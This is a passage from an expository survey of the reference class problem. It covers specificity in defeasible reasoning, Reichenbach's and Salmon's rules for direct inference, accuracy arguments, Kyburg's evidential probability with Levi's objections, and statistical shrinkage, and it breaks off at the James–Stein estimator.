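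Fred's case is still a poor candidate for a tie. "Students are normally not employed" describes exactly what we know about him. If 36% of students have jobs, as in the earlier example, then 36% is the figure to use for Fred, whatever the figure for adults. Wirth and Stolzenburg suggest breaking such ties in favour of the shorter chain of defaults. That would give the right answer for Fred but would again make some results depend on how many intermediate classes someone happened to write down.

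The amendment also creates preferences where Poole's criterion gives none. In another of Prakken's examples, a wall near a road has loose bricks. The landlord must deal with maintenance deficiencies, which include loose bricks, and the tenant must deal with dangers, which include loose bricks near a road. Under the amendment, the argument that the tenant must act is more specific, because it uses both facts about the wall. Prakken had already rejected this answer, which an earlier criterion of Loui's also gives. He argues that the rule about dangers covers all dangers, so nothing suggests that it was meant as an exception to the rule about maintenance.

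Poole's criterion therefore seems better for a dispute between two arguments, where transitivity rarely matters. The case for the amended relation is stronger when a program has to rank three or more arguments. Neither is easy to compute, and Wirth and Stolzenburg know of no general procedure for deciding either unless the rules are limited to a finite number of instances.

### Specificity as one priority among several

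A more specific rule does not always prevail. Suppose a town bylaw allows electric scooters in a park, and a later national law bans all motor vehicles from parks. The bylaw is more specific, but a court might follow the national law because it is newer or comes from a higher authority. Stolzenburg and colleagues note that systems designed for legal reasoning often rank specificity below such considerations. They cite a system that Prakken and Giovanni Sartor published in 1997, in which rules have explicit priorities and the priorities are themselves defeasible conclusions. The two sides can therefore argue about whether the newer rule or the more specific one should prevail.

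In simpler systems, a programmer lists which rules outrank which. Someone then has to update the list as rules are added, and a fixed list can give the wrong answer when the facts change. Stolzenburg and colleagues repeat an example from Dung and Son that has the same structure as the earlier case of Sam. Sam is an adult student who lives with his parents, and this breaks the chain that makes students more specific than adults. A programmer thinking of typical students would rank the student rule above the adult rule, and the program would conclude that Sam has no job.

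Dung and Son think a reasoner should draw no conclusion in such a case, and comparing whole arguments gives this result. Here the argument that Sam has a job starts directly from the fact that he is an adult. "Sam is a student" does not activate that argument, and "Sam is an adult" does not activate its rival, so neither argument is more specific.

Specificity is best defended as a default priority, used unless there is a reason to prefer another. *A Presumptive System of Defeasible Inference* (Loui 1986) argues that knowledge already implicit in the rules can resolve many conflicts without explicit priorities. Prakken (1991) points out that continental legal systems generally accept the principle, and that lawyers often regard a case as easy when one side has the more specific argument. Poole himself did not claim that specificity settles every conflict, and expected the best criterion to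 vary by field.

On this view, the park bylaw prevails by default, but the principle that national law overrides local law can defeat that default. A harder case is a conflict between an old law about scooters and a new law about all vehicles, both passed by the same parliament. Specificity favours the old law and recency favours the new one, so a court needs a further reason to choose between the two principles.

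## The view that the narrowest class with good statistics decides

The case for specificity is stronger in statistics than in law, because statisticians can judge a choice of reference class by how accurate the resulting probabilities are.

### Reichenbach's rule

In *The Theory of Probability*, Reichenbach (1949) recommends assigning a probability to a single case by using "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled".

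Fetzer (1977), in *Reichenbach, Reference Classes, and Single Case 'Probabilities'*, quotes the rule and Reichenbach's example of a 21-year-old man with tuberculosis. If there are good figures for 21-year-olds with tuberculosis, we should use those rather than the figures for all 21-year-olds or for everyone with tuberculosis. We can ignore details that make no difference to the death rate, such as the man's initials. Reichenbach expected that after enough narrowing the figure would stop changing noticeably. He didn't think it had to end up at 0 or 1, and cited quantum mechanics as evidence.

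Requiring reliable statistics makes the choice of class depend on what we know. The death rate among men of 21 is a fact about the world and doesn't change when a doctor finds that one of them has tuberculosis, but the doctor now has a reason to use a different class. Reichenbach accepted this because he held that the probability we give a single case is only carried over from a class.

Salmon (1971) points out in *Statistical Explanation* that the two halves of the rule often conflict, because narrowing a class tends to make its statistics less reliable. In the earlier hospital example, the rule does not settle whether 10 closely matching patients are enough. Reichenbach left this to practical judgement about how much the prediction matters. *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem* suggests that courts could use model selection, the methods by which statisticians decide how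 much detail their data can support.

### Why narrower classes give more accurate probabilities

Sample size is irrelevant if we know the frequencies exactly, so this is the best case for testing the "narrowest" half of the rule. Thorn, in *On the Preference for More Specific Reference Classes*, argues that the principle of total evidence, which requires us to use all our evidence, is not enough to justify preferring the narrower class. Suppose that 60% of a class has some property, 90% of a subclass has it, and an individual belongs to the subclass. The principle requires us to take all three facts into account, but it doesn't imply that the individual has a 90% probability of having the property.

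The argument from accuracy fills this gap. Its simplest version uses squared error: a forecast of q scores (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't, and lower is better. Divide a class into groups, where group i contains a share wᵢ of the members and has frequency pᵢ. If we forecast q for everyone in group i, the average error in that group is:

pᵢ(1 − q)² + (1 − pᵢ)q² = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + (q − pᵢ)²

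Only the last term depends on q, and it is zero when q = pᵢ, so the best forecast for a group is its own frequency. The frequency in the whole class is p = Σ wᵢpᵢ. If we use p for everyone instead of each group's own figure, the average error across the class rises by:

Σ wᵢ(p − pᵢ)²

Because a sum of squares cannot be negative, a finer partition never raises the expected squared error, and it lowers the error unless every group has the same frequency. The same proof applies if we divide the groups again. Salmon multiplies the sum, the variance of the group frequencies, by 4 to get a measure from 0 to 1 of how mixed a class is.

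As an example, suppose that 400 of 1,000 patients have a mild form of a disease and 600 have a severe form:

| Group | Patients | Recover | Error using 60% for everyone | Error using each group's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 400 | 90% | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Severe | 600 | 40% | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| All | 1,000 | 60% | 0.24 | 0.18 |

The narrower figures reduce the average error from 0.24 to 0.18, but the broad figure gives a better forecast for 280 patients: the 40 mild patients who fail to recover and the 240 severe patients who do recover. The narrower figures give a better forecast for the other 720.

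The proof therefore supports a policy for many cases but doesn't guarantee a better answer in any one of them. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* reaches a similar conclusion about machine learning, arguing that statistical tools can reduce the problem when someone makes many predictions at once but cannot solve it for an individual.

### Thorn's result for other measures of accuracy

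Squared error is only one way to measure accuracy. In general, a scoring rule gives a forecast r the score S(r, 1) if the event happens and S(r, 0) if it doesn't, and here higher is better. A scoring rule is proper if someone whose real probability is s can never expect to do better by reporting some other number r:

s·S(s, 1) + (1 − s)·S(s, 0) ≥ s·S(r, 1) + (1 − s)·S(r, 0)

Thorn proves that using the narrowest class is the best policy under every proper scoring rule. Two common examples of such rules are the logarithmic score and squared error with its sign reversed. The proof considers only policies that assign the same probability to individuals whom the available information does not distinguish. Without this restriction, the best policy would be an oracle that assigned 1 to every patient who was going to recover and 0 to everyone else.

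The proof is short. Take a group of n individuals whom we cannot tell apart, with a known frequency p. Every permitted policy gives all of them the same number r, so its total score for the group is:

n[p·S(r, 1) + (1 − p)·S(r, 0)]

This is the expression in the definition of a proper rule, with p in place of s, so it is largest when r = p. No rival can get a higher total in any group. This holds even if some patients matter more than others, provided the policy can recognise those patients, because they already form groups of their own and the result applies to each group separately.

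The theorem applies only to someone who judges every member of the group, or members drawn at random. The frequencies must also be point-valued, meaning that we know a single number, such as 40%, rather than a range, such as 30% to 50%.

The restriction to proper rules matters too, and Thorn concedes that someone attracted to linear scoring may not be persuaded. Linear scoring measures the distance between the forecast and the outcome, which rewards exaggeration. In the severe group, a forecast of 40%, the group's actual frequency, has an average error of 0.48, while a forecast of 0% has an average error of 0.40. But this is an objection to using frequencies as probabilities at all, and hardly one to preferring narrower classes. If we do use frequencies, those from the narrower classes still have a lower average error in the example under linear scoring, 0.36 compared with 0.48.

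### Precise broad figures and vague narrow ones

We often have an exact figure for a broad class and only a rough one for a narrower class. Thorn presents this as a dilemma. If we always use the broad class, we throw away relevant information. If we always use the narrower one, we end up with the class that contains only the individual, whose frequency must be 0 or 1, and we don't know which.

Thorn's solution is to estimate the frequency in the narrow class first, with the help of the broad one. Bill is a soldier in Company B, which has 100 soldiers, 25 of them non-commissioned officers (NCOs). He belongs to its ten-person command unit, in which either 20% or 30% are NCOs. The method has two steps:

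1. Consider every possible set of ten soldiers from the company that contains either two or three NCOs. Count how many sets there are of each kind, and use the proportions as the probabilities that the command unit has two or three.
2. Average the two possible frequencies, weighted by those probabilities. The result is the expected frequency in the command unit, which becomes the probability that Bill is an NCO.

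Thorn gives the proportions as 51.5% and 48.5%, and the final answer as 0.2485. The formula yields about 52.6% and 47.4%, which makes the answer 0.247, but the error does not affect the method. Bill's probability comes from the narrow class, and the broad class helps only to choose between the two frequencies consistent with the narrow information.

If we know nothing about the command unit's frequency, we apply the same reasoning to all sets of ten from the company. On average, these contain the same proportion of NCOs as the company, so the expected frequency is 25%. The same is true for sets of any size, including the set that contains only Bill, so the one-member class causes no problem. Thorn also extends the accuracy theorem to expected frequencies, but the theorem then guarantees only the highest expected accuracy, calculated from the probabilities used in the estimate.

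Those probabilities are the weak point, because the method treats the command unit as if it were picked at random from the company, which is not how armies choose command units. Suppose that a regiment of 1,000 has 250 NCOs, and that between 40% and 80% of its 100-person headquarters are NCOs. Random sets of 100 rarely contain even 40 NCOs, and larger numbers are rarer still, so the method gives about 41%. But a figure of at least 40% is strong evidence that the headquarters is not like a random set, and 60% would not be surprising. The method therefore works best when the narrow class is not known to be unusual. Kyburg's rules instead handle vague statistics by comparing the ranges themselves.

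A narrow class can also have precise statistics and still be useless. The class made up of Bill and all 25 NCOs in Company B is narrower than the company, and everyone in it is an NCO except possibly Bill, so the proportion of NCOs is at least 25/26. Read literally, Reichenbach's rule selects this class over the whole company and implies that Bill is almost certainly an NCO. Thorn excludes such gerrymandered classes, and any version of the rule needs to do the same. The accuracy theorem does not need this exclusion, because it compares groups that someone following a policy can identify without already knowing who the NCOs are.

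### Salmon's broadest homogeneous class

Salmon thought Reichenbach's emphasis on narrowness was a mistake. To estimate whether a man will be alive in ten years, we consider his age, occupation and health, but not his eye colour or licence plate number. Dividing the class by eye colour would leave the frequency unchanged and give us fewer cases from which to estimate it.

His alternative is to use the broadest homogeneous class. A class is homogeneous for an outcome if every subclass that can be selected without knowing the outcome has the same frequency of it. Forty-two-year-old steeplejacks are not homogeneous for survival, because some of them have advanced lung cancer. We should therefore narrow the class only until no relevant division is left.

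When the frequencies are known exactly, Salmon's rule gives the same number as dividing the class further, since irrelevant divisions do not change the frequency. The two approaches differ in samples, where Salmon's rule keeps more data, and in explanations. For example, most people recover from a cold within a week whether or not they take vitamin C, so a class restricted to people who took it wrongly suggests that the vitamin contributed to their recovery.

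We rarely know that a class is homogeneous. Salmon calls a class "epistemically homogeneous" when we suspect that a relevant division exists but do not know what it is, as with infections that respond differently to penicillin. He calls it "practically homogeneous" when we know which factors would matter, such as the exact force and angle of a coin toss, but finding them out is too much trouble. In practice, his rule therefore also depends on what we know and how much effort we can spare.

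The rule can also leave a tie. Salmon imagines a series of draws from an urn in which red comes up in a quarter of the prime-numbered draws and three-quarters of the even-numbered ones. Both classes could be homogeneous and equally broad. Only the second draw belongs to both, so there is no narrower series of draws to break the tie.

It is also hard to say which divisions should count. A definition has to forbid dividing accident days from other days, since that would make every class trivially uniform. Salmon (1977), in *Objectively Homogeneous Reference Classes*, shows that less obvious divisions cause the same trouble. Suppose that a town's newspaper reports each fatal accident the next day. The days with accidents are then exactly the days that follow an issue published two days before an accident report. This description picks out an issue that came out before the accident by referring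 to a report that came out afterwards. Salmon wanted to exclude such descriptions without appealing to what anyone knows, so that homogeneity would be a fact about the world.

### The class with one member

Fetzer doubts that this can work, for a reason that also applies to Reichenbach. One misty morning in March 1976, Fetzer's 1970 Audi failed to start. If we add enough details, such as the mileage, the garage and the cup of coffee he had drunk half an hour earlier, the description fits only that one attempt, and the frequency of starting in this class is 0. Every other event also has a description that fits it alone, so any class with a frequency between 0 and 1 contains narrower classes where the frequency is 0 or 1. According to Fetzer, no class with a frequency between 0 and 1 is homogeneous, and every detail that distinguishes one event from another counts as relevant, including the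 coffee.

One could block this by requiring reference classes to be infinite, as Salmon does when he refuses to treat the second draw from the urn as a class of its own. But Reichenbach allowed frequencies in finite classes. Fetzer adds that the description of the Audi happens to fit only one event, though logically it could fit more.

The objection is much more serious for a theory of what single-case probabilities are than for a rule about prediction. A class of one has no statistics before the outcome is known, so Reichenbach's rule excludes it by requiring reliable statistics. The exception is a mathematical quantity, which someone could in principle compute. *The Specific Evidence Rule* adds that a class with a single member has lost the generality that made reference classes useful. The proof about finer partitions is consistent with this, since dividing the 1,000 patients into classes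 of one would reduce the squared error to zero only for someone who already knew who would recover.

### Hájek's argument

Fetzer concluded that probability should not be defined by frequencies. He preferred the philosopher Karl Popper's view that it is a propensity, a physical tendency of a particular set-up to produce an outcome. Salmon had already warned that this only replaces the question of which class to use with the question of how to describe the set-up. But Salmon thought single cases posed no special difficulty for the logical view, in which probability measures how strongly evidence supports a statement, or for the subjective view, in which it is a person's degree of belief.

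Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the classical and logical views of probability also face the reference class problem. On the classical view, probability is the share of equally possible cases in which something happens, so it depends on how we divide up the cases. If a cube's side is between 0 and 2 cm, the probability that it is under 1 cm is 1/2 if we treat equal ranges of length as equally likely, but 1/8 if we treat equal ranges of volume as equally likely. On the logical view, probability varies with the evidence and with the language used to state it.

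Hájek argues that even the subjective view, which seems to be the best way to avoid the reference class problem, does so only by giving no advice. If a person's degrees of belief need only be consistent with one another, the probability that John Smith survives is whatever that person believes it to be. This does not explain why anyone should rely on such probabilities when buying insurance or choosing a treatment. If we also require beliefs to match known frequencies, we again have to decide which frequencies to use.

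Hájek separates the metaphysical question of what an event's probability really is from the epistemological question of which probability we should use. He answers the first by treating all probability as conditional. A person's probability of survival given that he is thirty can differ from his probability given that he has cancer without any conflict, just as a town can be at different distances from two cities. On this view, the person has no unconditional probability of survival. Hájek concedes that this leaves the epistemological question open.

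The same dispute arises in medicine, where Jonathan Fuller proposed that doctors treat probabilities as degrees of belief about individual patients. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, objects that this misidentifies the problem, which is to decide which objective considerations should shape those beliefs. This seems right, because a doctor who adopts Fuller's interpretation still has one recovery rate for everyone with the disease and another for patients of the same age, and must decide how to use them. The accuracy argument settles this when both rates are exact and one group contains the other, whichever interpretation of probability the doctor prefers.

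## Kyburg's rules for conflicting statistics

Doctors rarely know either rate exactly. A hospital's records might show only that between 30% and 50% of patients of a certain age recover. Henry Kyburg, a philosopher at the University of Rochester, built a theory of probability around such statistics. He first published it in 1961 and was still working on it forty years later.

### Evidential probability

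Kyburg called the theory evidential probability. Kyburg and Teng start from the ideas that probabilities should reflect frequencies in the world and that the probability of a specific event should depend on everything we know about it. A probability is therefore relative to a body of knowledge, the set of statements someone accepts, so two people who know different things can correctly give the same event different probabilities.

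Kyburg's theory uses direct inference, but with a range in place of a single frequency. Suppose we know that the proportion of As that are Bs is between l and u, and that some individual is an A. In *Semantics for Interval Probabilities*, Kyburg calls the interval [l, u] a potential probability of the statement "this individual is a B". Any other statement that we know to be true exactly when that one is has the same potential probability. If I have bet on a team, the probability that I win the bet is the probability that the team wins. The two ends of the interval are equal when we know the frequency exactly, and the interval runs from 0 to 100% when we know nothing about it.

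A statement enters the body of knowledge when its risk of error is below a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 5%, a doctor could accept a 95% confidence interval from a sample of patients and from then on treat it as known. Haenni, Romeijn and colleagues (2008), in *Probabilistic Logics and Probabilistic Networks*, add that the numbers inside the interval are not each acceptable estimates. If the probability of recovery is 30% to 50%, the theory gives no support to 40% over any other number in that range.

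Two potential probabilities for an event conflict if neither interval lies inside the other. For example, 30–50% conflicts with 60–80%. It also conflicts with 40–80%, even though a frequency of 45% would fit both intervals. It does not conflict with 10–90%, because Kyburg treats nested intervals as agreeing, with one more informative than the other.

### Richness, specificity and precision

Kyburg's procedure for discarding statistics, called sharpening, consists of three rules that we apply in order.

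The first is richness. If two statements conflict, and one takes account of a full joint distribution while the other uses only part of it, we discard the one that uses only part. (A joint distribution gives the frequency of every combination of two or more features.) Suppose a town has a large school, where 90 of the 900 pupils cycle, and a small school, where 90 of the 100 pupils cycle. An inspector tosses a coin to choose a school and then picks a pupil there at random. Only 18% of the town's pupils cycle, but the probability that the inspector's pupil cycles is:

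½ × 90/900 + ½ × 90/100 = 50%

We discard the 18% figure because it does not reflect how the inspector chose, which made each pupil at the small school nine times as likely to be picked as each pupil at the large one. Preferring the narrower class could not have settled the conflict, because 18% is a frequency among pupils, 50% is a frequency among two-stage picks, and neither class contains the other.

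Richness also gives priority to Bayes' theorem, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, when we have the statistics to apply it. Suppose a test gives the correct result for 90% of people with a disease and for 90% of people without it. Ann tests positive. She has the disease exactly if her result is correct, so one potential probability is 90%. But suppose we also know that 1% of the people tested have the disease. Out of 10,000 people tested, 100 have the disease, and 90 of them test positive. Of the 9,900 without it, 990 also test positive. So 90 of the 1,080 people who test positive have the disease, or about 8%. The 90% figure doesn't account for how rare the disease is, so we discard it and use 8%. In *The Scope of Bayesian Reasoning*, Kyburg calls this use of the theorem uncontroversial and notes that even R. A. Fisher, a founder of classical statistics, accepted it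 where the prior frequencies are known.

The next rule is specificity. If two statements conflict and one class lies inside the other, we discard the statement about the larger class. Loui's *Computing Reference Classes* gives an example from baseball. Suppose the New York Mets win 40–80% of their home games, but 10–60% of the home games in which Dwight Gooden pitches and Keith Hernandez bats. These intervals conflict because neither contains the other, so we use 10–60% for a game of this kind. We can't narrow this to the overlap, 40–60%, because the two intervals describe different sets of games. The Mets could win 75% of all home games and 20% of those with Gooden and Hernandez.

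The precision rule is to use the narrowest of the remaining intervals if they are nested. When Loui changes the figures to 30–50% for home games and 0–100% for home games with Gooden and Hernandez, we use 30–50%.

Conflicts can also remain at this stage when neither class contains the other. We then look at every group of intervals that includes every interval its members conflict with, find the smallest interval that covers each group, and choose the shortest of these covers. For example, suppose 20–90%, 40–60% and 50–70% are left. The last two conflict, so they form a group, and their cover is 40–70%. The interval 20–90% conflicts with neither, so it forms its own group. The answer is 40–70%, the shorter cover. *A Modification to Evidential Probability* (Murtezaoğlu and Kyburg, 1991) proposes a change that gives stronger conclusions when neither class contains the other.

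Haenni and colleagues call this last rule "strength" and describe it as controversial, unlike the other two.

### Vague statistics for a narrow class

Reichenbach left the reliability of a class's statistics to practical judgement, whereas Kyburg compared their precision, expressed as intervals. Loui summarises Kyburg's rule as preferring the narrower class unless its interval contains the broader class's interval. A vague interval for a narrow class therefore never displaces a more precise one that lies inside it.

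This is a sensible way to treat a class we know almost nothing about, but the cut-off is abrupt. In the earlier hospital example, 800 of 1,000 patients recovered, but only 5 of the 10 who closely match the new patient did. If the doctors accept statements with a 5% risk of error, the intervals are about 77–82% for all patients and 19–81% for the matching ones. The interval for matching patients falls about one percentage point short of containing the interval for all patients, so the two conflict, specificity applies, and the new patient's probability of recovery is 19–81%.

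Suppose the doctors are more cautious and accept only a 1% risk of error. Both intervals get wider, to about 77–83% and 13–87%. The second now contains the first, so they don't conflict, and by the precision rule the answer is 77–83%. Asking for more certainty about the evidence has turned a very vague answer into a precise one, because the rules either keep a statistic or drop it altogether.

### One case through all three rules

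Return to the school inspector, and suppose the chosen pupil is in the final year and lives more than a mile from school. We have four statistics:

| Class | Share who cycle | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All pupils in the town | 18% | Out, by richness |
| Pupils picked by the inspector's method | 50% | Out, by specificity |
| Those in the final year | 55–65% | Kept |
| Those in the final year and over a mile away | 20–90% | Out, by precision |

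The 18% conflicts with the 50%, which takes account of how the inspector picks pupils, so the richness rule removes the 18%. The 50% then conflicts with the 55–65% for final-year picks, which are a subclass of all picks, so the specificity rule removes the 50%. The interval for pupils who live over a mile away contains 55–65%, so the two don't conflict, and the precision rule selects the narrower one, making the probability that the pupil cycles 55–65%.

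Without the richness rule, the 18% would remain and conflict with both of the other remaining intervals, and the answer would widen to 18–90%. Without the precision rule, the answer would have to cover both remaining intervals and would be 20–90%.

Preferring the more precise interval can mean ignoring a relevant factor. Living over a mile away could easily affect whether someone cycles, and the interval of 20–90% leaves room for a large effect. We use 55–65% because we have no good statistics on distance, not because we have found that distance is irrelevant.

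### Loui's program

In the 1980s Ronald Loui, then at Rochester, wrote a program that applied an earlier version of the rules. The program gathers the classes known to contain the case, sorts their intervals from strongest to weakest, and checks whether the strongest conflicts with any others. If its class takes priority over every class with a conflicting interval, usually because it is a subset of those classes, the program uses that interval. If not, it tries the next one.

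Checking whether two intervals conflict only requires comparing their end points. Proving that one class lies inside another takes much longer, so Loui's program checked for conflict first. Even so, he found that most of the work went into finding candidate classes and working out which contained which. The program started from the classes with known statistics and tried to prove that the case belonged to each. Loui came to prefer starting from the case and following known links upwards, for example from "home games with Gooden" to "home games", because this finds each class and the classes that contain it at the same time.

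Loui judged two parts of Kyburg's system essential. Intervals allow some statistics to be stronger than others, and separating frequencies from probabilities lets us settle a conflict between frequencies before assigning any probability. He thought much of the rest was dispensable. He had programmed the search for equivalent statements but found it convenient rather than necessary. Kyburg's general set-theoretic language mostly got in the way, and it was easier to give a complicated class a simple name and enter its relations to other classes by hand. Loui even considered a language in which one class lies inside another only if its description adds further conditions.

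He did need one unusual kind of class, to combine statistics from two classes when there is little information about their overlap. Suppose the Mets win a share p of home games and a share q of games in which Hernandez bats. We pair each home game with each Hernandez game, keep only the pairs in which both games had the same result, and find the share of those pairs that are wins:

pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

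If p is 60% and q is 70%, the formula gives about 78%, which is higher than either. It assumes that the two figures are independent evidence and, in effect, that the Mets win half their games overall. If they win 60% overall, playing at home makes no difference, and 70% would be a better estimate. Loui would allow the combined figure only if it does not conflict with what we know about home games in which Hernandez bats.

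He concluded that the system handles conflicting evidence as claimed, but that a fact anywhere in the database may affect an answer, so a program cannot do much of the work in advance. He thought it promising for tasks such as diagnosis, where avoiding errors matters more than speed. Loui's dissertation, *Theory and Computation of Uncertain Inference and Decision* (1987), includes an implementation and an extension of Kyburg's system.

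### Levi's objection about conditioning

The philosophers Isaac Levi and Teddy Seidenfeld objected that Kyburg's rules can violate conditioning, the standard Bayesian principle for learning from evidence. Someone who conditions on E gives each statement the probability it already had assuming E is true. If their probability is a range, they do this for every probability function in the range.

Levi (2002), in *Indeterminate Probability and Change of View*, uses an example with two urns that has the same structure as Ann's test. Suppose we know nothing about how common the disease is. Before the test, the probability that Ann has it is 0 to 100%. If a share p of the people tested have the disease, the share of positive results that are correct is:

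0.9p / (0.9p + 0.1(1 − p))

This can be anything from 0 to 100%, depending on p, so someone who conditions on a positive result still has a probability of 0 to 100%. Under Kyburg's rules, the answer is 90%. The interval from 0 to 100% contains 90%, so the two don't conflict, the richness rule doesn't apply, and the precision rule selects the exact figure. A negative result would give Ann a probability of 10%. Levi complains that such a theory would give "something for nothing", since it derives a precise probability from complete ignorance and one test.

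The formula gives 90% only when p is one half, so anyone who follows Kyburg here behaves as if half the people tested had the disease. In Kyburg's favour, 90% of all test results are correct whatever p is. But Ann knows that her result is positive, and if p is 1%, only 8% of positive results are correct. The overall figure is still 90% because nearly all the negative results are correct.

We can discard the 90% if we know only that fewer than half the people tested have the disease. The formula then gives a range that stops short of 90%, so the two conflict, and the richness rule removes the 90%. Most doctors know at least this much about a rare disease, but it leaves them with a range from 0 to almost 90%.

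In *Probability Logic and Logical Probability*, Levi (2007) argues for conditioning by discussing, in general terms, bets that are called off. An example is a bet that pays £100 if Ann has the disease, with all money returned if she tests negative. If she tests negative, accepting the bet has the same result as declining it, so only the positive case matters in deciding what to pay. Learning that she has tested positive rules out a possibility that was already irrelevant, and Levi concludes that the bet should be worth the same before and after. Kyburg's rules provide no basis for any particular price before the test, but they make £90 a fair price after a positive result.

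Another of Levi's examples seems worse for Kyburg. A coin toss decides whether someone draws a ball from urn A, which is 90% red, or from urn B, which is either 80% or 90% red. The probability of a red ball is therefore 85–90%. We then learn that the ball came from urn B, where the interval is 80–90%. Because this wider interval contains 85–90%, we keep the earlier answer under Kyburg's rules. But urn B may well be only 80% red, and the lower limit of 85% comes from averaging in urn A, which we now know wasn't used.

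The same draw can also produce probabilities that do not fit together. Urn A's other balls are blue, while urn B has 1% white balls and the rest blue. For white, 0.5% for the whole procedure conflicts with 1% for urn B, so we use 1%. For blue, we keep the whole procedure's interval of 9.5–14.5%. (Levi gives the upper limit as 19.5%, but his figures imply 14.5%.) If red has a probability of 90%, the top of its interval, and white has 1%, only 9% is left for blue, which is below blue's interval.

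### Kyburg's answer

Kyburg accepted that his rules violate the principle but denied that rationality requires following it, and he argued against it in *Against Conditionalization* (Bacchus, Kyburg and Thalos, 1989). His view allows conditioning when the prior comes from known frequencies, as when 1% of the people tested have the disease. Without such frequencies, someone who wants a useful answer has to get the prior from somewhere else.

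In *Semantics for Interval Probabilities*, Kyburg describes two ways to deal with missing statistics. We can assume things we do not know, such as a prior, or we can disregard some of what we do know. People disregard information whenever they treat the next toss of a coin as just a toss, not as a toss by Jane on a Tuesday. Kyburg prefers this second approach because the resulting probability is still based on a frequency we know to be real.

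Kyburg also argued against Levi's requirement that we always use the narrowest class to which we know the case belongs. In *Levi, Petersen, and Direct Inference*, he discusses Petersen, a Swede, supposing that 90% of Swedes are Protestants. If someone picks Petersen at random from among Swedes, the chance that he is a Protestant seems to be 90%. Kyburg argues that Levi's requirement, applied generally, gives trivial results, since the narrowest class of all contains only Petersen.

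This is a good reason not to always use the narrowest reference class, but it does not answer the argument about called-off bets. Levi did not expect that argument to persuade Kyburg, who had already given up another common requirement, that a rational person accept everything that follows from what they accept. Someone who accepts claims whose probability passes a threshold can accept, for each ticket in a huge lottery, that it will lose, without accepting that every ticket will lose.

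Like Kyburg, Levi allows ignorance to be represented by a range of probabilities rather than a single number. But Levi thinks people have to choose and revise their priors in the context of a particular inquiry, and doubts that any fixed program could do this for them. Kyburg's rules don't require anyone to choose priors, which makes them more convenient for a computer working from a database.

Kyburg's defence works better for Ann's test than for urn B. If we refuse to use the 90% for Ann, we have only a range from 0 to 100%, which doesn't help us decide whether to treat her. For urn B, the narrower class already gives a useful answer of 80–90%, and we can use it without inventing a prior.

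## The view that broad and narrow classes should be averaged

Under Kyburg's rules, the hospital uses either the recovery rate for all its patients or the rate for those who most resemble the new one. Many statisticians would instead take a weighted average of the two, giving more weight to the rate that is likely to be closer to the truth.

### Bias and variance

Suppose that 30% of all patients with some disease relapse within a year, and that we know this figure almost exactly from many thousands of records. A new patient belongs to a narrower group whose true relapse rate is 36%, but we don't know this rate and have records of only 20 people in the group.

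If we use the broad rate for this group, we are always 6 percentage points too low. Statisticians call a consistent error of this kind bias, and here its square is 0.06² = 0.0036. If we use the 20 records instead, we are right on average, but any particular sample may be far off. The variance of a proportion p in a sample of n is p(1 − p)/n, which in this case is:

0.36 × 0.64 / 20 ≈ 0.0115

An estimate's expected squared error is its variance plus the square of its bias. The narrow sample's expected squared error is therefore about three times that of the broad rate, even though the sample comes from the right group. More records from the group would reduce the narrow sample's variance but leave the broad rate's bias unchanged. The two errors are equal when 0.2304/n = 0.0036, or n = 64, so the broad rate does better until we have 64 records.

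This gives a definite meaning to Reichenbach's "reliable statistics", but only for someone who already knows that the true rate is 36%.

### The shrinkage weight

To find the best average of the two rates, we need some symbols:

- m is the broad rate, which we know.
- θ is the group's true rate, which we don't know.
- x is the rate in a sample of n members of the group.
- σ² is the variance of a single observation, which is θ(1 − θ) for a yes-or-no outcome.
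- τ² is the average squared difference between m and the true rates of groups like this one.

We estimate θ by wx + (1 − w)m, where w is the weight on the narrow sample. The error is w(x − θ) + (1 − w)(m − θ). Sampling noise has nothing to do with how far the group lies from m, so the expected squared error is:

w²σ²/n + (1 − w)²τ²

A larger w adds variance and removes bias. Setting the derivative to zero gives wσ²/n = (1 − w)τ², so the best weight is:

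w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

Statisticians call this method shrinkage because it pulls the noisy estimate towards the broad rate. If groups typically differ from the broad rate by 6 points, then τ² = 0.0036 and the weight on our 20 records is 0.0036/(0.0036 + 0.0115), or about 0.24. The expected error falls to about 0.0027, which is lower than for either rate alone. If 9 of the 20 patients relapsed, we would estimate the group's rate at about 34%.

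Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by τ²/n gives w = n/(n + σ²/τ²), which in this example is n/(n + 64). The broad rate therefore counts for as much as 64 extra patients from the group, 30% of whom relapsed. As real records accumulate, those 64 matter less:

| Records from the group | Weight on the group's own rate | Error, own rate only | Error, broad rate only | Error, weighted average |
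|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.0115 | 0.0036 | 0.0027 |
| 64 | 0.50 | 0.0036 | 0.0036 | 0.0018 |
| 200 | 0.76 | 0.0012 | 0.0036 | 0.0009 |
| 1,000 | 0.94 | 0.00023 | 0.0036 | 0.00022 |

If we knew the group's rate exactly, the weight would be 1, which agrees with the earlier proof for exact frequencies. A class with no observed members gets a weight of 0, so the class that contains only the new patient, which was half of Thorn's dilemma, doesn't affect the estimate.

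In the hospital example, where the two rates were 80% and 50%, shrinkage gives about 68% if groups of patients typically differ from the overall rate by 10 points. Unlike the answer from Kyburg's rules, this estimate changes gradually as the evidence changes, but it depends on τ, the typical difference. It would be 76% if τ were 5 points and 59% if τ were 20 points.

### Stein's theorem

We can't estimate how much recovery rates vary between groups from ten patients, but we can from data on other groups. Surprisingly, this data can help even when the groups are unrelated, according to a theorem the statistician Charles Stein published in 1956.

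Suppose we want to know the average height of people in the United States, Norway and Japan, and we have a separate sample from each country. The obvious estimate for each country is the average of its own sample. Vassend, Sober and Fitelson explain in *The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox* that no other method beats this for every possible true value if we are estimating only one average. But if we are estimating three or more, another method always has a lower expected total squared error.

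Willard James and Stein gave a simple version of such a method in 1961. Let X₁ to X_k be the sample averages, measured on a scale where each has a variance of 1, and let μ be any guess made in advance. The James–Stein estimate of the i-th true average is:

μ + (1 − (k − 2)/S)(Xᵢ − μ), where S = Σ(Xᵢ − μ)²

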